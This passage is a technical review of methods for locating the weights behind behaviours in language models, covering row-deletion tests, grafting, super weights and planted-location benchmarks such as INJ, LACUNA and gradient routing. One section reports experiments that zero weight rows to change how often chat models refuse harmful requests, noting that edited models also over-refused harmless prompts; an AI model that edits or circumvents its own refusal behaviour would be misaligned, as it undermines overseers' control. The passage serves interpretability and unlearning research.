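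Deleting 30 per cent of the rows is a drastic test. Even with the combined ranking, perplexity rose to six times its original value, and relevance propagation gave lower accuracy than a random order. Smaller deletions separate the methods more clearly. With the bottom 5 per cent deleted, perplexity was 12.6 for the combined ranking, 13.3 for integrated gradients and 71 for relevance propagation, against 4,175 for activation size and 77,800 for Wanda.

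The order of the methods also varies between models. In Gemma-3-12B, deleting the 10 per cent of rows ranked lowest by Wanda or activation size left perplexity at its original 19.0, while deleting those ranked lowest by integrated gradients raised it to 57. At 20 per cent, deletion by Wanda or activation size ruined the model, while deletion by integrated gradients raised perplexity only to 71. The two simple methods correctly identified a group of useless rows in this model, but their rankings were unreliable beyond that group.

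### Choosing layers and choosing rows

In a pooled list, the scores determine both how many rows come from each layer and which ones. To separate these effects, Eswar and colleagues deleted random rows, taking the same number from each layer as a given method had. In Llama-3.1-8B, perplexity was 98 after deleting the rows chosen by integrated gradients and 1,301 after deleting random rows with the same layer counts, so the method had found unimportant rows within the layers.

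The control that kept only the layer counts from relevance propagation had a perplexity of 459, lower than the 830 for the rows the method chose. In Qwen3-8B the figures were 649 and 724. Eswar and colleagues compare these controls with the combined ranking, which did much better at 66, and conclude that layer counts alone don't explain its success. But for relevance propagation by itself, the whole advantage over a random order seems to come from choosing the right layers.

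Another control shuffled the ranks from integrated gradients before averaging them with those from relevance propagation. The perplexity was 119, higher than the 66 from averaging the unshuffled ranks but far below the 830 from relevance propagation alone. Some of the benefit of combining the rankings therefore does not depend on information from integrated gradients.

Eswar and colleagues also suggest that the rows on which two methods disagree are especially informative. Deleting the rows that only relevance propagation placed in the bottom 30 per cent gave a perplexity of 28, better than the combined ranking's 66. But the two methods' lists overlap by about half, so this set contains only about 10 per cent of all rows. Deleting 10 per cent of rows using the combined ranking gave a lower perplexity of 16.

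### Deleting rows to make a model refuse

A ranking may identify generally important rows without identifying those behind a particular behaviour. For a more specific test, Eswar and colleagues tried to make four chat models refuse more harmful requests by zeroing rows. Their target function was the average score of tokens that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of tokens that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure". They used 64 pairs of harmful and similar harmless prompts for each of five kinds of request and computed

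score of row i = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts − λ × rank for general language modelling

The first two ranks measure how strongly the row promotes compliance. The calculation sets scores that favour refusal to zero before averaging, so that opposite effects on different prompts can't cancel. Subtracting the second rank removes rows that promote compliance with any request, and λ sets how strongly to protect rows that the model needs for ordinary text.

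They tried 36 combinations of λ and the number of rows. For each kind of request, they kept the combination that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts, subject to limits on perplexity and on refusals of harmless prompts. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B refused after the edit:

| Kind of request | Rows zeroed with relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | Random rows in the same layers | Integrated gradients, own settings |
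|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81% | 27% | 84% |
| Crime | 2% | 93% | 26% | 84% |
| Adult | 1% | 50% | 4% | 54% |
| Medical | 10% | 77% | 0.3% | 58% |
| Legal | 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 54% |

Here the choice of rows within each layer clearly mattered, unlike in the general test of relevance propagation. Activation size, one of the most stable rankings, reduced refusals of hateful requests from 49 to 12 per cent, the opposite of the intended effect. Of the two successful methods, integrated gradients did better in nine of ten comparisons in the smaller Llama models, while each method did better in five comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B.

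The two methods succeeded with largely different rows. In each model and for each kind of request, only 3 to 6 per cent of the rows in the top 1 per cent of at least one list were in the top 1 per cent of both. The overlap between relevance propagation and a random list was about 0.5 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, for hateful requests, relevance propagation favoured late layers and integrated gradients favoured early ones. A ranking that passes this test therefore doesn't identify a unique set of rows.

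Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, with many small sets of rows each "sufficient" for it, meaning that zeroing a set is enough to cause refusals. But the rows they zeroed promote compliance, so the experiment is closer to a test of whether compliance depends on them. The result could also occur without redundancy. In the example network, deleting either a or b removes the product a·b·x, although neither can replace the other. Similarly, if early and late rows both contribute to a compliant answer, two very different deletions could stop it in the same way.

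The edits had much more effect than edits to random rows, but they also changed other behaviour. For hate and crime, the edited Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 8 per cent of the matched harmless prompts. On a harder test, using harmless prompts that look harmful, the successful methods raised refusals from 30 per cent to between 57 and 88 per cent. After the hate and crime edits, accuracy on maths word problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points from 51 per cent.

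### Deletion and untrained states

Deleting many parts of a network may cause damage because it puts the network into a state it didn't encounter in training, and not because anything important was lost. This is similar to the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. For input features, some researchers address this problem by retraining the model after each deletion. Retraining doesn't help locate weights, because it lets the remaining weights compensate for the deleted ones.

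Eswar and colleagues give four reasons why the objection doesn't explain their results. They argue that deleting the top rows and deleting the bottom rows cause the same general disruption, so it cancels out of the gap. A random ranking should have a gap near zero or below it. In the refusal test, deleting random rows from the same layers did not have the same effect. The edited models also still answered harmless prompts and wrote fluent text, which a broken model could not do.

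Their own figures undermine the argument from cancellation. The random ranking had gaps of about −117,000 in Llama-3.1-8B, −5.1 million in Qwen3-8B and −3 billion in Gemma-3-12B. Two random deletions of the same size differ only by chance, so gaps this large show that the shock does not cancel reliably. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and a perplexity above that is worse than uniform guessing. Most of the gaps at 30 per cent therefore depend on how badly a ruined model fails. In Qwen3-8B, activation size had a gap of 311 million and integrated gradients had a gap of 27 million, although deleting the bottom rows gave a perplexity of 65,900 for activation size and only 229 for integrated gradients. The perplexity after deleting the bottom rows is much more informative than the gap.

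The other two arguments are stronger, at least for hate and crime. In Llama-3.1-8B, the successful edits for these requests raised perplexity by only 2 to 4 points, and the model still distinguished harmful prompts from similar harmless ones. For medical and legal requests, the edits that zeroed about 10 per cent of the rows raised perplexity to between 40 and 52 and reduced accuracy on the maths problems to zero, so general damage to the model may explain some of those refusals.

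## How many weights a behaviour needs

A ranking doesn't specify how many components to take from the top. The smallest number that will do has a definite value only after the researcher has fixed the component type, the target function F, the reference value, the inputs and the share τ of the behaviour to keep:

k(τ) = the size of the smallest set S for which F(only S kept) ≥ τ × F(full network)

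Everything outside S is set to its reference value. Some researchers instead measure the share of the gain over an empty network, as the faithfulness curve does. The two measures are equal in the example network with a reference of zero, because the empty network gives y = 0.

At x = 1 the full network gives 11, so keeping 90 per cent means reaching 9.9. That takes at least three of the five weights: {a, b, u} gives 10 and {a, b, v} gives exactly 9.9, but no pair gives more than 6. Choosing weights in the order ranked by single ablations takes four, because that ranking puts c ahead of u and its top three give only 7.

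Small changes in the question change the answer:

| Share of y to keep | Reference value | Inputs | Smallest sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Zero | x = 1 | {u} or {v} |
| 50% | Zero | x = 1 | {a, b} |
| 90% | Zero | x = 1 | {a, b, u} or {a, b, v} |
| 95% | Zero | x = 1 | {a, b, c, u} or {a, b, c, v} |
| 90% | Zero | x = 1 and x = −1 | {a, b, u, v} |
| 90% | Earlier checkpoint (a = 1, b = 2) | x = 1 | {a, b} |

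The second input, x = −1, requires both u and v rather than just one of them. The term max(u·x, v·x) is −3.9 at this input, but it becomes zero if either weight is zero.

Five weights have only 32 subsets, so all of them can be checked. A real network has far too many, and a search through some of them may stop before it finds the smallest set that works. For example, if the goal is to keep 35 per cent of the behaviour, someone might delete weights one at a time until any further deletion would take it below that level. The search could end at {a, b}, because removing either weight leaves none of the behaviour, even though u alone would have been enough. Published counts are therefore upper limits on k.

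### Weights changed by fine-tuning

The smallest fractions come from comparing weights before and after fine-tuning. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review or deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. They then looked for a few weights whose fine-tuned values would give the original model the new skill when copied into it, a procedure they called grafting. To choose the weights, they started with the 0.001 per cent that had changed most in fine-tuning, then used 100 steps of gradient descent to add or drop weights.

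Grafts of fewer than 8,500 weights, or 0.01 per cent of the total, kept at least 95 per cent of the fine-tuned model's accuracy on all 12 tasks tested with the larger of two sizes of training set. With the smaller size, they kept only 93 or 94 per cent on three tasks. GPT-2 needed 0.05 per cent of its weights. Choosing the weights that had changed most during fine-tuning worked much less well for grafts this small.

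A graft can keep 95 per cent of the accuracy with less than 95 per cent of the skill, because guessing gets some answers right. On one task, deciding whether a sentence answers a question, accuracy fell from 88.0 to 84.7 per cent. The graft kept 96 per cent of the original accuracy, but only about 91 per cent of the improvement over guessing, which would get 50 per cent right. The grafted model also behaved differently from the fine-tuned one. On tasks that compare two sentences, the two models gave the same answer only 89 per cent of the time on average. The grafted model was also much less overconfident.

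The count also depends on how the model learned the task. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent in their main experiments. When they fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser, they found no small graft that worked well until they added a training penalty on the total movement of the weights. Two models can therefore perform a task about equally well even if fine-tuning concentrated the change in a few weights in one model and spread it across many in the other.

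In a model fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, the sets of weights for different tasks overlapped very little. Grafting one task's set helped with that task and a few closely related ones, which is good evidence that the sets were specific. Combining the sets for a group of tasks kept around 70 per cent of the accuracy gain on those tasks, even though each set was learned separately.

Later grafting experiments mostly count something larger than a weight. Nief and colleagues varied the words at which the model uses its fine-tuned weights, so their result is a small number of positions in the sentence. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) transplanted the query, key, value and output weights of a single attention head from a mature checkpoint into early ones that still favoured the wrong answer. This was enough to make all of them favour the right one. *Transferring an analysis of human brain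 organization to language models* (2026) grafted blocks of layers from a reasoning-trained model into an instruction-tuned one, moving the block two layers at a time. This can show the depth at which a graft has most effect, but not how few weights are enough.

### Neurons in an ordinary language model

Experiments that treat activations as the components measure how much of the network's computation on a given prompt is needed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on subject-verb agreement, for example choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The researchers ranked components on 300 sentence pairs per task, kept the top k, set the others to their average activations, and tested the result on 40 new pairs.

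When neurons were ranked by a score based on relevance propagation, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and the test counted each one separately at every position in the sentence. Ranking by integrated gradients required a larger set, so part of the circuit's apparent size was due to the weaker ranking.

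The choice of component mattered far more. The researchers needed about 100 times as many numbers when they ranked those that each MLP block adds to the residual stream instead of the activations of the neurons inside it. Both are lists of single numbers, but a neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own activation, which creates pressure during training to line up useful distinctions with individual neurons. There is no comparable pressure to favour one coordinate of the residual stream over another.

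Keeping just over 80 per cent of the preference required roughly 100,000 connections between the top 1,000 neurons.

The same paper traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It lists 257 neurons whose scores passed a cut-off, from which the researchers picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They tested small groups of neurons by strengthening or weakening them, but did not check whether the whole list was sufficient, so neither number is an estimate of k.

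### Networks trained to have few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, obtained much smaller circuits by forcing most of the network's weights to be zero. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so training has less opportunity to spread a computation over many neurons.

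The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they learned a mask over neurons, attention channels and points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. They fixed everything outside the mask at its average over the training text. They then looked for the smallest set of these components that gave a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86 per cent for the right answer. When sparse and dense models had equal general ability, the sparse models' circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections.

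The smallest example is a circuit of 12 nodes joined by nine weights, which closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP block writes two signals at the opening mark. One is positive for any quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

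Another circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, shows how much the number of weights depends on the changes a researcher allows. One attention layer writes the nesting depth, and the next largely repeats and amplifies it. Gao and colleagues deleted the second layer's contribution and scaled up the first layer's to compensate. To check this, they replaced the second layer's signal with a multiple of the first's throughout the training text, which did much less damage than deleting the second layer's signal. Still, the smaller circuit works only with an adjustment that the original network doesn't contain.

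They also found that the usual shortcuts give misleading circuit sizes. Ranking by attribution scores gave much larger circuits than the learned mask at every target loss. Using activations from a paired prompt as the reference made good scores easier to get but missed parts that matter equally for both prompts, as activation patching does in general. In a task about whether a variable holds a set or a string, it missed the part that carries the variable's name, which is the same in both prompts.

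The nesting circuit averages its bracket signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The unpruned model did fail in this way, as did dense models of similar ability. This confirmed prediction is the strongest evidence that the circuit describes the intact model. A sufficiency test alone could not have provided this evidence, because it is run only after most of the network has been removed.

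The count of nine weights is for a sparse model and is not an estimate for ordinary dense ones. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models. It also warns that one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

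### A single weight that breaks the model

A much-cited result seems to locate almost everything in one number. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one weight in Llama-7B to zero and the model began to write gibberish:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
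| 7,000 of the largest other weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, its main activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

"The Super Weight in Large Language Models" reports super weights in several model families, with at most six per model, in the output matrices of MLP blocks. One run of the model on any prompt is enough to find them, because a super weight produces an activation far larger than the rest.

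That activation hardly depends on what the prompt is about. Sun et al. found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that such activations stay largely constant whatever the input and act like biases. Qiu argues in *On the Functional Role of Outliers in Large Language Models* that they combine with normalisation to set the scale of all the other activations. Removing the super weight also makes Llama-7B assign more probability to common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicts "cold" with 81 per cent confidence, but without the super weight its top choice is "the".

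So the super weight is necessary for nearly every behaviour but isn't specific to any of them. Suppose the example network multiplied its final output by one more weight, s = 1. Setting s to zero would make the output zero for every input, but so would keeping s and setting all the other weights to zero. We would learn nothing from its high score about how the network computes the product or the maximum. The same applies to larger components, such as the very few "super experts" that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* identifies as crucial to how a model works.

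Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletions at the published positions in five models, and perplexity rose by a factor of hundreds or more in each. Deleting the two largest candidate weights in five other models had no measurable effect. They chose these weights by size instead of looking for the activation spike, so they may have deleted the wrong ones. The result therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that super weights are not universal, but it does show that size is a poor way to find them.

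They also tried to teach OLMo-1B a multiple-choice science test by training only its largest weights, in sets of 100 to 8,192. Accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, the level expected from guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same kind of matrix raised accuracy to 64 per cent, though they ran this comparison only once. A model has only a handful of super weights in the original sense, so most of the weights in the larger sets can't have been super weights. But the result still suggests that training the weights that seem most important can be a bad way to teach a model a new skill. Panigrahi and colleagues had more success when they retrained only the weights in their grafts, starting from the original model. Accuracy came close to that of full fine-tuning.

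### Why the counts differ so much

These answers range from nine weights to many millions. The 200 neurons in Llama have 12,288 weights each, or up to 2.5 million in total. That total excludes the attention heads, which were not among the components and kept working. Arora and colleagues traced a trained behaviour in a Llama model of 8 billion weights to 1 per cent of them, or about 80 million.

Most of the difference arises because the count leaves out the base model's existing abilities, which a fine-tuned skill relies on. RoBERTa could process English before it was fine-tuned to classify reviews, so a graft doesn't have to supply that ability. Panigrahi and colleagues measured this effect by repeating the search with zero as the reference value. Without retraining, even 90 per cent of the weights failed to reproduce the skill, whereas 0.01 per cent had been enough with the original weights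 in place. Changing only the reference value raised the count more than 9,000-fold for the same kind of model and task.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which training just 13 numbers with reinforcement learning brought a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion weights to 91 per cent accuracy on maths word problems. The 13 numbers control a change that spreads over whole layers, so they are not 13 of the model's own weights. The researchers decided in advance which numbers to train, so they did not locate the weights behind the behaviour. The result suggests that the base model already had nearly all the ability it needed, and that a very small adjustment was enough to bring it out. Learning from worked examples took updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance.

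Coarse components increase the number of weights. In the example network, if a and b form one component and u and v form another, two components reach 90 per cent, but they contain four weights, one more than necessary. A neuron or a row contains thousands of weights even if only a few of them matter, and a block of layers contains millions. Comparing a count of weights with a count of neurons or layers is therefore rarely meaningful.

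The threshold for success and the test inputs account for much of the remaining variation in these counts. Making an early checkpoint prefer the right answer is a much weaker requirement than matching the mature model's confidence. Nief and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's five most likely next tokens, and the accuracy they measured changed with that number. The test inputs are often narrow. Two hundred neurons handle agreement in sentences built from four templates, but they should not be expected to handle English grammar in general. By contrast, the pruning described earlier aimed to preserve a one-layer model's predictions on all kinds of text, and it left about 50 million virtual weights.

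### More than one sufficient set

If a small set of components is sufficient, at most that many need to keep their own values to produce the behaviour on these inputs when everything else is set to its reference value. The model may not rely on all of them, because a sufficient set such as {a, b, v} can include an idle backup.

Real models can also have more than one way to produce a behaviour. Nief and colleagues found two ways of retrieving a new fact, either of which was sometimes enough. Eswar and colleagues made Llama refuse harmful requests more often by zeroing either of two largely different sets of rows. If two researchers publish different sets for the same behaviour, each set may be sufficient, so the disagreement alone is not evidence that either search failed.

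In the example, a and b appear in every sufficient set, and removing either one lowers y to 5. The third member can be u or v. Reporting only {a, b, u} hides the difference between a weight that the network needs and one that has a substitute. Repeating the search from different starting points, or with some of the chosen components excluded, would help to distinguish the two.

The opposite test is to remove the set from the full network. Removing {a, b, u} leaves 4.9, or 45 per cent of the output, because c and v are still there. Removing {a, b, u, v} leaves only 1. A set that has to pass both tests is therefore larger than one that only has to be sufficient, and it is more likely to include the backups. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* applied both tests to subject-verb agreement. Setting the 200 or so neurons to their averages, with all the others intact, did almost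 as much damage as setting every MLP neuron to its average, so the remaining MLP neurons evidently contain no effective substitute for these sentences.

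## Tests against weights whose role is known in advance

Two rankings can both pass a test yet locate a behaviour in different weights, as those from relevance propagation and integrated gradients did in the refusal experiment. To find out which ranking is right, a researcher needs to know beforehand which weights implement the behaviour.

Another attribution method can't supply that answer. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) call checking one method against another circular, because it measures only whether the two agree. In the example network, single ablation and integrated gradients both give the backup v a score of zero, so they agree but miss its role.

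For a stronger check, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, looked for vectors in a model's weights that encode a concept. To identify them, they worked out which words each vector promotes. Ablating these vectors removed the model's knowledge of the concept, which is good evidence that they matter but doesn't rule out that other weights matter too.

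Researchers can avoid the circularity by planting the behaviour in weights they choose before the network learns it. They can train only those weights on new information, let each type of training data change only its own set of weights, or make the network follow a program they have written.

### Recall at k and AUC

Two measures compare a ranking with a planted location:

recall at k = planted components among the top k / all planted components

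AUC = share of pairs, each with one planted and one other component, in which the planted one scores higher

A tied pair counts as half. AUC stands for the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of planted components that score above a cut-off against the share of other components that do, for every cut-off. This area equals the share of pairs given by the formula.

Suppose a ranking of six components runs planted, other, other, planted, other, other. The top two include one of the two planted components, so recall at 2 is 0.5. There are 2 × 4 = 8 pairs of one planted component and one other. The first planted component ranks ahead of all four others and the second ranks ahead of two, so the AUC is 6/8 = 0.75. A random order of N components has an expected recall at k of k/N and an expected AUC of 0.5.

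A high AUC doesn't guarantee that the top-ranked weights include the planted ones. If a network has a million weights and the 1,000 planted ones rank from 50,001 to 51,000, the AUC is 0.95 but recall at 1,000 is zero.

### Injecting one sentence into chosen neurons

*Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) introduced two tests, only one of which has planted locations. That test, the INJ benchmark, uses 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older text, so they could not have seen these definitions.

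For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model and randomly chose 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent of its feed-forward neurons. They trained only the output weights of those neurons, until the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly.

They then tested whether five methods could find the neurons. Three were single ablation, integrated gradients and hard concrete masks. The fourth, Slimming, also learns a mask, but it penalises the sum of the mask values, which leaves many of them between 0 and 1. The fifth multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its output vector and uses no target function. The methods used only the trained model. Comparing it with the original checkpoint would have made the task trivial, since only the planted weights had changed.

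The table gives each method's recall when 0.1 per cent of neurons were planted and the method selected its top 0.5 per cent in every layer. The last column gives the time needed to score all the neurons in Pythia-6.9B for one memorised sequence.

| Method | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete mask | 93.7% | 68.0% | 86.7% | 82.3% | 1 minute |
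| Slimming | 94.4% | 69.5% | 73.9% | 71.0% | 12 seconds |
| Single ablation | 90.9% | 31.9% | 26.6% | – | 8.5 hours |
| Integrated gradients | 84.8% | 29.7% | 30.2% | 39.6% | 43 minutes |
| Activation size | 51.5% | 30.6% | 52.5% | 59.5% | 0.3 seconds |
| Random | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | – |

The learned masks were clearly the best in the three larger models. Chang and colleagues attribute this to masks switching off many neurons together, while the other methods consider each neuron separately. Single ablation takes hundreds of times as long as learning a mask and found less than a third of the planted neurons in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B.

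Recall is lower when each method may select only as many neurons as the researchers planted. With this limit, Slimming found 58.9 per cent of the planted neurons in GPT-2 Small. The best possible recall averages about 78 per cent, because each method had to pick three neurons from each of the 12 layers. The researchers chose the roughly 37 planted neurons at random across the layers, so some layers contain more than three and others fewer.

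Activation size is the weakest method in GPT-2 Small, but it beats integrated gradients in both Pythia models. This is surprising because the score ignores what the neuron does to the output. One possible explanation is that the injection lengthened the planted output vectors. If so, the score would be detecting a side effect of the injection and would be less useful in a model whose memories formed in the ordinary way.

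All the methods did worse when the researchers planted the sentence in 1 per cent of the neurons instead of 0.1 per cent. For hard concrete masks in GPT-2 XL, recall fell from 47.5 to 29.7 per cent when the method selected as many neurons as there were planted ones. The model probably doesn't need so many neurons to memorise one sentence, so training may have left some of them with no role in it. Recall counts those neurons as missed even though a method is right to leave them out.

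### Deleting text that a model memorised by itself

The DEL benchmark uses passages that models had memorised in their original training. Chang and colleagues collected 505 for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, licence terms and postal addresses. Nobody knows which neurons hold these passages, so for each passage they set the highest-scoring neurons to zero and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured this for all the other memorised passages, which a deletion specific to one passage should not affect.

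The table shows the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, after deleting 0.5 per cent of the neurons in every layer except the lowest:

| Method | GPT-2 XL, target passage | GPT-2 XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target passage | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete mask | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Single ablation | 46.1 | 4.8 | – | – |
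| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation size | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Integrated gradients seems to be the most specific method, but it does less damage to the target passage. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting only the top 0.1 per cent chosen by the hard concrete mask lowered the score on the target passage by 29.2 points and on the others by 3.8. Deleting the top 0.5 per cent chosen by integrated gradients had a similar effect, so the two methods are about equally specific when they do similar damage.

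None of the methods found neurons that served only one passage. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons selected for one address often damaged other addresses, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the methods are imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related text. The INJ benchmark can't settle this because each of its models contains only one planted sentence, so there is no second one whose neurons a method could select by mistake.

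Memories also appeared to be spread over many layers. When the researchers used integrated gradients to choose a fixed number of neurons to delete, choosing from all layers erased the target passage more effectively than choosing from a single layer. The lowest layers were the exception, but deleting neurons there also damaged the other passages.

### Gradient routing

Freezing most of the network is practical for one sentence, but a model can't learn much else at the same time. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe a way to plant behaviour during ordinary training. During backpropagation, the method multiplies some of the gradients by a number that depends on the training example:

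routed gradient = α(example, connection) × ordinary gradient

If α is 1 everywhere, this is normal training. If α is 0 on a connection, the example can't change any weights through it. The forward pass is unchanged, so the whole network still computes each output.

In one experiment, researchers trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct them. They routed the gradients for digits 0 to 4 to one half of those numbers and the gradients for 5 to 9 to the other half, and added a penalty on large values. To test the split, they trained a separate decoder on the second half alone. It could reconstruct 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same picture every time.

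The separation is less clean in language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which training on the token "California" could change only the weights that write to one coordinate of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, that coordinate was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although they had not routed those tokens. They call this absorption. Once the coordinate carries a useful signal, the model uses it for related text and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

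Other behaviour can also end up in a planted region. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the researchers routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. The effect looked specific to biology only after they trained the model further on web text for a short period and then retrained it on two biology documents, which left increases of 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text.

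Absorption helps someone who wants to remove a dangerous ability, because labelling a few examples can capture much of that ability. It helps less in a test of attribution, because the researcher knows which weights the routed examples could change, but not everything else those weights do.

### LACUNA

Boglioni and colleagues applied the same idea to individual weights in July 2026 to test unlearning methods, which aim to remove particular information from a trained model. They used 1,200 profiles of invented people, with details such as email addresses, phone numbers and driving licence numbers, and divided them into six groups. They assigned each group a non-overlapping, randomly chosen 5 per cent of the maskable weights. The maskable weights were all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer blocks.

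The researchers then continued training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of ordinary text, text about the profiles, and questions and answers about them. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group, while ordinary text could change any weight. They later used 150 of the profiles to train the last two blocks to answer questions, and kept only the profiles whose details the models could recite. Three groups supplied the information to forget, and three supplied the information to retain.

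This training had little effect on general ability, but the models memorised less than without masks. When the masks covered 1 or 2 per cent of the weights per group, neither model memorised enough to be usable. Panigrahi and colleagues used far smaller grafts, but these transferred a different kind of skill and used weights selected for how well they worked, whereas Boglioni and colleagues chose their weights at random.

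A planted location should not be recognisable from the weights alone, though activation size may have revealed it in the INJ benchmark. To check for this problem, Boglioni and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the masks from the model's weights. It scored 0.485 on a standard accuracy measure, against 0.438 for guessing, so the training had left only a faint trace.

To calculate an AUC, they gave each weight a score based on what an unlearning method had done to it. Some scores measured the size of the change, and others whether it reversed the change from the planting. A third kind compared the change with the effect of the same method on a model without planted data. The researchers also combined the scores, and reported whichever version gave each method the highest AUC. The table covers email addresses in the 1B model, except for the last column:

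| Method | Weights it may change | Answer tokens still reproduced | AUC | AUC range, four kinds of data and both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | Output matrices in some feed-forward blocks | 63.2% | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | Modules selected using gradients | 36.8% | 0.500 | 0.500–0.501 |
| SimNPO | Any | 17.7% | 0.515 | 0.512–0.516 |
| OracleGrad | Only the planted weights | 1.6% | 0.915 | 0.910–0.915 |

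SimNPO, the best of the three ordinary methods, suppressed most of the email addresses, but its changes were barely more concentrated in the planted weights than random changes would be. The researchers specified which weights OracleGrad, a simple gradient method, should change, so its AUC of 0.915 is only a check on the measure. The AUC is probably below 1 because some planted weights hardly changed and so could not be distinguished from the weights outside the mask.

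The AUC can also be low for a method that chooses its weights well but changes few of them. The three groups to be forgotten occupy 15 per cent of the maskable weights. Suppose a method changes only 1 per cent of the maskable weights, all of them planted. If the score is the size of the change, the planted weights left unchanged tie with every unplanted weight, and the AUC is 0.533. AlphaEdit and MemFlex change only certain parts of the network, so this could explain some of their result. It can't explain all of it, because Boglioni and colleagues found no improvement when they measured precision only within those parts.

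The researchers also trained the unlearned models to answer questions about other people, then prompted them repeatedly for the forgotten email addresses. OracleGrad models leaked the fewest addresses, SimNPO models leaked more, and AlphaEdit and MemFlex models leaked many. For phone and driving licence numbers, SimNPO was as resistant to this attack as OracleGrad. But in the 7B model, SimNPO lowered scores on a broad test of knowledge by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by 1.5 at most. Knowing which weights to change may account for these differences, but the methods also have different training objectives. Running OracleGrad on a random mask of the same size would distinguish between the two explanations.

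LACUNA scores where unlearning methods change the weights. It does not directly rank attribution methods, and an unlearning method that changes the wrong weights might still have been able to score the right ones highly. The released models and masks could be used to compare attribution methods directly, by having each one score every weight for its contribution to reciting the details to be unlearned. But this would work only for methods that score individual weights. Because the masks are random, a row of 2,048 weights contains about 307 planted ones, usually give or take 16. All rows are therefore nearly the same, and a method that scores whole rows or neurons would have almost no differences to detect. Boglioni and colleagues also tried masks made of whole heads and neurons, and the models memorised the details about equally well, but the benchmark does not use these masks.

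### Networks that follow a known program

Unlike the INJ benchmark and LACUNA, which plant information, some tests plant a procedure, so researchers know what each component computes. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights without training. One of its programs calculates, at each position in a text, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled network, a feed-forward block marks every "x" with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks. The architecture also requires an attention block before these and a feed-forward block after them, but both do nothing.

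The role of each weight in a network compiled by Tracr is known for certain, but the network is unlike a trained one. Tracr gives every variable in the program its own direction in the residual stream, and Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *InterpBench* that most of the weights are zero. A method could do well on such a network and fail on one where computations share weights.

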